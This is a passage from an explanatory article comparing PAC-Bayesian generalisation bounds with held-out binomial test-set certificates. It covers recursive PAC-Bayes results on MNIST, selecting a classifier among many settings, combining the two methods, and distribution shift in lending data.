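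Foong and colleagues also proved that, whatever convex function replaces the binary kl, the standard method of proof cannot give a bound that is tighter, on average over data sets, than the kl bound with ln(2√n) removed. Nobody has proved that this shortened bound is valid. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) still treats the removal of the term as an open question, even for a learner that outputs a single hypothesis. If the posterior equals the prior, the shortened bound is the Chernoff bound. The standard method therefore can't produce a PAC-Bayesian bound that reduces to the binomial tail, and Foong and colleagues leave finding another method as an open problem.

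The binomial tail gave the best certificates at the 40% split, but the classifiers it certified had about twice the true error of the PAC-Bayesian ones, which had learned from all 30 examples. Someone who cares more about accuracy than about a tight certificate would choose the PAC-Bayesian classifier here. The tasks are artificial, though, and few users have 80,000 similar problems on which to tune a prior. Foong and colleagues also note that picking the best split strictly needs a union bound, which they left out for every method.

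*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (November 2026) found a similar boundary on real data. It varied the held-out share of the training data from 0.1% to 50%, for language models adapted to act as judges. With very small shares, the PAC-Bayesian certificates were tighter on all the benchmarks, by up to 0.27. The held-out bound became tighter than the certificates at a share of about 10% on two benchmarks and 1% on a third. On a fourth, the two methods stayed within 0.03 of each other. Many developers hold out 10% anyway. The comparison used the Chernoff version of the held-out bound, and using the binomial tail instead would have moved the boundary further in favour of the held-out bound.

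*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes the best PAC-Bayesian bounds for neural networks in general as significantly weaker than estimates from a train/test split.

### Using the same data for the prior and the bound

Sample splitting gives a PAC-Bayesian bound a better prior, but the usual version has the same drawback as a test set: the examples that shaped the prior do not count towards the bound. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, found a way to count them. They split the risk of the posterior into two parts,

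R(ρ) = [ R(ρ) − γR(π) ] + γR(π),

where π is a prior learned from the first part of the data and γ is a constant, usually below 1.

The last term, γR(π), needs a bound on the risk of the learned prior π. This prior is itself a posterior relative to an earlier, data-independent prior π₀. The Seeger-Maurer theorem allows a posterior to depend on any of the data, so it bounds R(π) using the whole sample, including the examples used to learn π.

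The term in brackets is an excess risk, and it can be bounded only with examples that were not used to choose π. If the two classifiers err on mostly the same examples, the excess varies little and a suitable inequality bounds it tightly. For each example, the program draws one hypothesis from each distribution and subtracts γ times the prior's loss from the posterior's. The difference can be −γ, 0, 1−γ or 1. Wu and colleagues write it as a sum of three binary variables and invert the binary kl for each.

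The learner can repeat the split, so that each posterior becomes the prior of the next stage. If B_t is the bound after stage t, then

B_t = (bound on the excess risk at stage t) + γB_(t−1).

With eight stages and γ = 1/2, the first bound on MNIST was 0.612, but after seven halvings it contributes less than 0.005 to the final bound. The last stage had an excess bound of 0.074, and adding half of the previous stage's bound of 0.166 gave a final bound of 0.158. Most of the learning happened early, on few examples, and the KL term fell from about 1,850 at the second stage to about 18 at the last.

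The experiments used neural networks with Gaussian weights and 60,000 training images. The table gives the certificate and then the test error of the randomised classifier, averaged over five runs.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Prior fixed without data | 0.457 / 0.335 | 0.464 / 0.384 |
| Prior learned on half the data | 0.408 / 0.371 | 0.440 / 0.413 |
| The same, with excess risk over one reference classifier | 0.192 / 0.151 | 0.342 / 0.285 |
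| Recursive, two stages | 0.321 / 0.139 | 0.404 / 0.266 |
| Recursive, eight stages | 0.158 / 0.097 | 0.242 / 0.192 |

Eight stages gave both the lowest certificates and the lowest errors, which is rare among the methods in the earlier sections. With only two stages, the certificate was looser than the older excess-risk method's.

A test set still gives a tighter certificate. With 10,000 held-out images, an error of 0.097 gives a binomial certificate of 0.102 at 95% confidence, and an error of 0.192 gives 0.199. The error on MNIST is about three times that of Masegosa and colleagues' equally weighted forests. Few people would use these networks, but the results are much better than those of other PAC-Bayesian methods in the same setting.

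### Searching many settings

PAC-Bayesian bounds have a clearer advantage while a lender is still choosing a classifier. The theorem holds for every posterior at once, so the lender can try thousands of trade-offs between accuracy and fairness on the training data, compute a certificate for each, and keep any of the resulting classifiers without correcting for the number tried. The lender can also use the bound to guide training, but cannot use held-out errors this way because the classifier would then depend on the examples used to test it.

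Choosing among finished classifiers by their held-out errors requires a correction, but the correction is often small. For a hundred candidates fixed before anyone looks at the held-out data, a union bound raises the certificate on Adult from 17.0% to 17.8%. PAC-Bayesian bounds keep their advantage when the search covers a continuous set of weights, or when each new candidate is chosen using earlier results.

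The freedom to search applies only under one prior, but the correction for trying several is also small. With 60 priors, the certificate in the running example rises from 0.116 to 0.119.

Selecting by PAC-Bayesian certificate has a second problem, which no correction removes. The lowest certificate can belong to a much worse classifier, as happened with the partition bound on MNIST, because the certificate depends not only on errors but also on the KL term and, for votes, on how evenly the weights can split. On a fixed held-out set, the binomial limit rises with the number of errors, so the classifier with the lowest certificate also has the fewest errors.

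The two methods work well together. A developer can hold out a fifth of the data, train on the rest with a PAC-Bayesian objective, and certify the result on the held-out data with the binomial tail. Reporting the smaller of the two certificates requires assigning δ/2 to each, which on Adult raises the held-out limit only from 17.0% to 17.1%.

### When future cases differ from the sample

Both methods assume that the examples are independent and that future cases come from the same distribution. Foong and colleagues say this assumption is probably an unrealistic simplification in many areas where people need guarantees, such as health care. Researchers have extended PAC-Bayesian bounds to some kinds of dependent data, but no bound computed from an old sample can cover an arbitrary change in the population.

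Even a modest change in the population can matter more than the choice of bound. Let d be the total variation distance between the old and new populations, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. The error rate can be up to d higher on the new population, and the old sample contains no information about d. If d is 0.05, the limit of 17.0% on Adult becomes 22.0%.

A change in the data is easier to handle when only the mix of groups changes and each group's error rate stays the same. In the loan example, the overall error is 10.4% when the smaller group makes up a fifth of the applicants and 11.2% when it makes up three fifths. A certificate for the overall error does not cover the new mix, but separate limits for each group still hold, and the lender can average them, weighted by the new shares, to get a limit on the new overall error.

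Lending data often violate the assumption from the start. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its labelled sample contains only applicants whom an earlier rule approved. A certificate computed from that sample by either method does not cover applicants whom the earlier rule would have refused. A new rule may also change who applies.

A held-out test is easier to renew. The developer can collect labelled cases from the current population and compute a new binomial limit without retraining the classifier. If the error rate is still 16.2%, a thousand recent cases give a limit of about 18%.
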